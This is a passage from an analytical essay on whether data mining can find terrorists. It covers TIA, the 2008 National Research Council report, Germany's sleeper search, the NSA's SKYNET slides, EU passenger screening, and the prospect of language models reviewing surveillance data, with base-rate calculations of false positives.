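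Popp and Poindexter's nearest equivalent for terrorism was an experiment at Guantanamo Bay. Analysts trained a program on reports from hundreds of interrogations, and it ranked detainees of unknown status by how closely they resembled known terrorists or known non-terrorists. Popp and Poindexter reported, from conversations with the analysts, that the program had not wrongly labelled anyone a likely terrorist, but they called this evidence anecdotal. Officials at the base had decided who counted as a known terrorist. If those officials had misjudged some detainees, the program would have learned their mistakes, and its agreement with them would prove little. The detainees were also already under suspicion, so the experiment could not show how many false positives the program would produce among ordinary people.

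Even if every later test were perfect, the first test would still have to examine everybody. Popp and Poindexter argued that a system violates someone's privacy only if the person suffers a tangible loss, such as a wrongful arrest. By that definition, Taipale's first test does no harm to the 299.7 million people it clears. Harper disagreed in written answers to the Senate. He accepted that a large government store of personal data might cause no immediate harm, but thought it was still a threat because some officials abuse their power.

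Popp and Poindexter wanted to leave the data with its owners. A device they called a privacy appliance would stand between analysts and each database, hide people's identities and keep a permanent log of every search. This would prevent some abuses, but they admitted that the appliance needs a trustworthy outside body to oversee it, and that finding one is "often the hardest problem to solve".

### Language models as reviewers

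Popp and Poindexter already hoped that software would do much of the reading. In one experiment on political instability in Southeast Asia, they estimated that a person would need 117 years to read 1.2 million documents, while their software would need less than one year, including setup. They were measuring labour saved, though, and fast software can still misinterpret documents.

Language models can read and summarise ordinary text, which has made this kind of work much cheaper and more flexible. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* says recent results suggest that software agents built on these models could give an unskilled worker the abilities of a team of trained intelligence analysts. The Argument, an online magazine, stresses that the models can draw very strong inferences from little data.

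If this is right, language models could weaken two premises of the case against TIA. They could review 300,000 flagged people without taking agents away from other work, and they could use evidence that a search of payments and phone records misses. A model that read the aid worker's emails would probably identify why that person travels to war zones, and could clear them where three tests on records had failed. The second stage needs independent errors, which are more likely when the reviewer reads new evidence.

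The rarity of terrorists still sets a demanding standard. For half the people left on Taipale's list to be terrorists, a model would have to clear 99 percent of the innocent people on it while keeping nearly all the terrorists. Researchers could measure how well the model clears innocent people fairly easily by running it on a random sample of ordinary people's files and treating every flag as an error, since almost everyone is innocent. To measure this among people the first test has already flagged, they would need to investigate a sample of them. Measuring how well the model keeps terrorists is much harder, because it requires a good number of real plotters' files from before their attacks.

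*The frightening future i.e. present of AI surveillance* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an informal experiment that ran Anthropic's Claude Code on search histories AOL had released in 2006, covering about 650,000 users. The interpretation of one history depended on a few queries about whether homosexuality is sinful. Without them, according to the essay, the user might just be "a pious, gay Catholic". The AOL data does not include the truth about its users, so the experiment can show what the model inferred but not how often it was wrong.

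Just Security, a law and policy site, warned in 2026 that using language models on intercepted communications would undermine the standards that are supposed to make intelligence reliable. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) says that AI enables mass spying in the way that computers and networks enabled mass surveillance, and that people can now question AI about video footage in ordinary language. The article he discusses gives the example of searching for a car that has passed the same spot several times in a short period. The driver might be scouting a target, but is far more likely to be looking for a parking space. AI makes such searches easier to run without making the behaviour any more distinctive.

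Cheap automated review could also remove the main privacy benefit of working in stages, that only a few people undergo the most intrusive tests. Suppose a model can read one person's file for ten cents. Reviewing the people flagged by Taipale's first test would cost about $30,000, but reading the files of all 300 million Americans would cost only $30 million, less than TIA's budget for 2003 to 2005. An agency would then have little financial reason to screen people with a milder test first, and any limit would have to come from law or contract. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) describes one such limit, a ban on mass domestic surveillance in the Pentagon's contract for a pilot of Claude on its classified systems. The two sides later had a public dispute. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to use their AI on classified networks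 for "lawful operational use".

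## What did the National Research Council conclude, and what have deployed systems shown?

*Report Casts Doubt on Anti-terrorism Tools* (Schaffhauser, 2008) reports that in 2005 the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation requested a study of data mining against terrorism. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, set up a committee of 21 experts. Its co-chairs were William Perry, a former US defence secretary, and Charles Vest, the president of the National Academy of Engineering. David Jensen, Jeff Jonas and Kim Taipale briefed the committee, so it heard from both sides of the argument over false positives.

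The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) offers officials a way to judge programmes like TIA, which had "loomed large in the background" from the start of the committee's work. It does not evaluate any particular programme. The committee prepared the report without classified material, reasoning that the principles of data mining are the same in secret programmes. That is true of the base rate arithmetic, but without that material the committee could not report how well any secret system performed.

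### What the committee rejected and what it accepted

Three of the committee's 13 conclusions bear directly on whether a system like TIA could work:

- **Conclusion 4:** Officials who deploy and use a programme must apply "criteria more demanding than 'it's better than doing nothing.'"
- **Conclusion 6:** Data mining has proved valuable to businesses, for example in detecting fraud, so there is reason to explore whether it can help against terrorism. But detecting and stopping an attack is "vastly more difficult" than the problems businesses use it for.
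- **Conclusion 7:** Pattern-based data mining is useful "primarily if not exclusively" for helping people decide where to send scarce investigators. Officials should never arrest or search people, or deny them rights, "solely on the basis of a data mining result". Automated terrorist identification, by data mining or any other known method, is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

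In the last sentence of Conclusion 7, the National Research Council used "automated terrorist identification" narrowly, to mean software that searches large databases for any anomaly that might indicate a plot, without a definite idea of what a threatening pattern would be. The committee expected most anomalies to be innocent and thought the false leads would overwhelm any reasonable number of investigators.

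The committee was more favourable to searches for a definite pattern. Analysts could look for the kinds of preparation that preceded earlier attacks, which might expose similar plots and would at least push terrorists towards untried methods. They could also work out the few practical ways of attacking a particular target and search for signs of each, even if nobody had attacked it that way before. This is close to DARPA's main plan for TIA, in which a red team would invent the attacks. So the committee did not reject TIA's whole approach, though it wanted analysts to treat a match only as a reason to look further.

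In Appendix H, the technical part of the report on data mining, the National Research Council called subject-based searches "certain to be very useful" when investigators already have a suspect or an event to start from. It also supported research on something like a search engine for counterterrorism, with tools to detect aliases, gather the records of a person and their associates, group related events and index surveillance video. These tools would not need past plots to learn from. Even a program that could recognise only innocent behaviour might help by removing cases that analysts would otherwise have to read.

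The committee was less definite in Appendix H than in Conclusion 7 about software that discovers new patterns. In the appendix, it wrote that "the jury is still out" and that it did not know whether many useful patterns of terrorist behaviour exist. The two passages are compatible if the appendix concerns a tool for analysts and the conclusion concerns a system that identifies terrorists by itself, but the committee did not make that distinction clearly.

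Press summaries mostly left these distinctions out. Schneier (2008) made the strongest claim in his headline, *Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work*. Nextgov's *Time to Reassess Data Mining* (2008) repeated a CNET blogger's summary that data mining produces too many false positives to be reliable. The Noisy Channel's blog post *NRC Report* (2008) had a similar headline but observed that the committee seemed mainly to want oversight and objective evaluation. The National Research Council's online summary called data mining "less helpful for counterterrorism" than for spotting consumer fraud. Schneier's headline fairly describes the committee's view of hunting for anomalies but is wrong about the other uses.

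### Learning and testing without known terrorists

Jonas and Harper had argued that there are too few attacks for software to learn from. The National Research Council largely agreed, and added that the same shortage makes a finished program hard to test. It compared the problem with scanning airport baggage. Baggage scanning provides plenty of examples because many passengers pack forbidden items, often by mistake, and an inspector can open a bag to see whether the scanner was right. But the committee knew of no data set that covered a varied group of people and correctly identified the terrorists among them.

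Missed terrorists are harder to count than false positives, because investigators would have to find them among the people the program did not flag. The committee considered asking analysts to label the records of tens of thousands of people, but expected them to find very few of interest. With 1,000 terrorists among 280 million people, a random sample of 28,000 would have about a one in ten chance of including any.

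The committee also considered two ways to get more training examples. Analysts could count people with weaker links to terrorism as targets, but a program trained on those examples would flag more innocent people. Analysts could also add invented terrorists to the data, but a program trained on analysts' judgments would at best imitate those analysts on a larger scale, and might miss any plot they would miss.

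The committee also suggested testing programs on real past attacks by hiding the September 11 hijackers' records in a large database and checking whether a program could find them. It regarded success as necessary but not sufficient. A program designed with hindsight, such as Hank Asher's at Seisint, could pass without being able to find the next plot.

### Why more data can make things worse

Harper and Jonas objected that everyone is unusual in some way, and the National Research Council gave a statistical reason for this. The more characteristics a program considers together, the more likely a person's combination of them is to be unusual.

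Suppose a program checks 20 independent traits, such as how often people travel or how much cash they withdraw, and each trait is unusual in 5 percent of people. The chance that someone is ordinary in all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent, so the other 64 percent are unusual in at least one. Flagging only people with five or more unusual traits reduces the number, but it would still flag about 720,000 of 280 million Americans. Real traits are not independent, because someone who travels a lot will probably also spend money in unusual places. People with many unusual traits are therefore more common than in this calculation, and most of them are still innocent.

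More data also means combining more databases, which introduces errors. People change their names and addresses, clerks misspell them, and some people share a Social Security number. If a program merges the records of two people with the same name, one person's fertiliser purchase and the other's trip to a war zone can look like one suspect's behaviour. The opposite mistake, leaving one person's records in separate files, can hide a real plotter. The committee noted that 10 percent or more of linked data may contain errors of this kind, and that linked records tend to be about as accurate as the worst database they came from.

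The committee was more optimistic about countering evasion than USACM, which had expected terrorists to make their behaviour look statistically normal. It thought some patterns would be hard to hide, and that a varied set of programs would be harder to evade than any single one. Keeping the methods secret would also help, but the committee recognised that this conflicts with the public's right to know what the government is doing.

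The committee warned that human review can fail too, because staff, especially young and inexperienced ones, may "play it safe" and accept whatever the computer concludes. This matters for Taipale's plan to screen people in stages, because a reviewer who defers to the first test will repeat its errors. It also matters for Conclusion 7, since an official who approves every match is in practice acting on the data mining result alone.

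### A test for programmes

The National Research Council committee's main recommendation was that agencies evaluate every such programme before deploying it and regularly afterwards. They should first establish whether the programme works. It should have a clear purpose and a scientific basis, and should pass tests in simulations, on historical data and in the field, against people trying to defeat it. Somebody other than the agency or vendor promoting it should check the results. Agencies should also establish whether the programme complies with the law and with American values. The acceptable rate of false positives would depend on the purpose of the search and on what happens to the people it flags. Those people should have a way to get mistakes corrected. The committee also wanted permanent logs, yearly audits and, for sensitive data, approval from a court or another outside body. It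 knew of no data mining programme then in operation that had undergone such an evaluation, though it allowed that secret ones might exist.

### The German search for sleepers

Appendix H describes one search of a real population whose result is known. According to the National Research Council, after September 11 German police built a profile from the hijackers' social characteristics. It covered Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, lived in Germany legally and came from one of 26 countries. The police searched the registers of residents, universities and foreigners and found about 32,000 matches. They compared these with a second database of some 4 million people who had useful knowledge or access, such as pilots and employees of nuclear power plants. That left 1,689 possible sleepers.

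The police investigated them and after a year had not identified a single one. They had processed data on about 8.3 million people. They ended the search in the summer of 2003, and in 2006 Germany's constitutional court declared it unconstitutional.

Finding nobody would prove little if there were no sleepers. Nobody knows how many there were, but if they had been as common as terrorists in the *Scientific American* editorial's example, 8.3 million people would have included about 30. The police arrested seven suspected members of a terrorist cell in Hamburg, and none fitted the profile. That is better evidence against the profile, because it shows that it was missing the kind of people it was meant to find. But the profile described who the hijackers were and used little about how they prepared, so its failure is weaker evidence against a search for preparations like the one DARPA had planned.

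### SKYNET

The US National Security Agency later tried to learn a pattern from behaviour. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces leaked NSA slides from June 2012 about a program that searched for couriers working for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The program scanned about 55 million phones that had been seen in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Analysts searched call and movement records for phones whose owners behaved like known couriers, who travelled more than most people. This was a pattern-based search because the analysts deliberately did not trace calls from known suspects.

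The program's developers had seven known courier phones. In each test they set one aside, trained the program on the other six and on ordinary phones chosen at random, and checked whether it could find the seventh. They assumed that the random phones did not belong to couriers, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare. Their first method compared each phone with the average courier. When they set it to miss half the couriers, it flagged between 20 and 43 percent of the other phones, depending on the version.

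A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reduced the false positive rate to 0.18 percent with the same share of misses. The analysts then took phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", kept those with "interesting" travel patterns and added them, and the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

These rates are far lower than the 1 percent that most of TIA's critics had assumed. But 0.18 percent of 55 million phones is 99,000, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out, and 0.008 percent is still 4,400. Precision depends on the number of couriers, which is not in the slides, so the table uses two guesses.

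| Training data | False positive rate | Other phones flagged | Flags that are right, with 100 courier phones | Flags that are right, with 1,000 courier phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 10 |

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, called the NSA's use of the method "ridiculously optimistic". SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* quotes the remark, which first appeared in Ars Technica, but adds that Ball considers random forests a good algorithm. He objected to the training data, according to Nextgov.

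The 50 percent miss rate was measured on only seven couriers, so the true rate could easily be 20 percent or 80 percent. The false positive rate is just as uncertain. It is in effect the share of random phones that scored higher than the middle courier of the seven, and a different courier in that position could have changed it a great deal. If the seven belonged to one network, finding each of them from the other six would also be easier than finding a courier who worked for somebody else. Adding phones from intelligence reports gave the program more examples, but analysts had chosen those phones partly for the travel patterns the program was supposed to discover.

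The analysts also ranked all 55 million phones. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, about 33 times the number expected by chance, which was less than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track". It suggests that the ranking had some value for choosing leads, which is the use the National Research Council had accepted. But people under surveillance are not necessarily couriers. The extra training phones came from intelligence reports, so the NSA was probably already watching some of them. Unless the analysts left those phones out of the count, some of the 21 may have been phones the program was trained on.

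Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the program gave the highest score to one that the NSA thought probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Nextgov notes that he often travels to conflict areas to report. The program may have measured his movements correctly, but phone records alone could not show this obvious innocent reason for them.

Experts also disagreed about how the NSA used SKYNET. Press reports in 2016 connected it with American drone strikes in Pakistan. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites the Guardian writer Martin Robbins, who questioned whether anyone ever used its results to choose targets. The article calls it unlikely that SKYNET selected anyone by itself, and more likely that human analysts used its results as one of several sources. It adds that nobody could settle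 the question without more openness about the drone programme. The slides fit this more cautious view, since the analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that "much remains". The slides show an experiment on real data, but do not establish that anyone died because of it.

### European passenger records

The European Union routinely screens air travellers under a 2016 directive. Airlines send booking records to national police units, whose software compares them with watch lists and with criteria for suspicious travel. Only the comparison with criteria is a pattern-based search. Watch lists contain people the authorities already want to find, and their false positives are often cases of mistaken identity.

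In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a challenge by a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains. The court observed that in 2018 and 2019 staff checks found at least five out of six people identified by the automated screening to be incorrect matches. This precision of up to one in six is a poor comparison with the much lower figure that the base rate argument predicts for terrorists, because the screening also looks for people involved in serious crimes such as drug trafficking, who are far more common. The figure also combines matches from the watch lists with matches from the criteria, so it does not show how often the criteria are right. A match that staff confirm is a better lead, but the person may still be innocent.

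The court accepted that false positives and possible misses limit the system's usefulness, but did not think they made it unsuitable. It upheld the directive and restricted how governments may use it. Staff must review every match individually before anyone acts on it. Police units must also set the criteria in advance, and may not use self-learning software that changes them without human review. The court reasoned that such software might make it impossible to find out why a passenger had been flagged, which would make it hard for that person to challenge the result.
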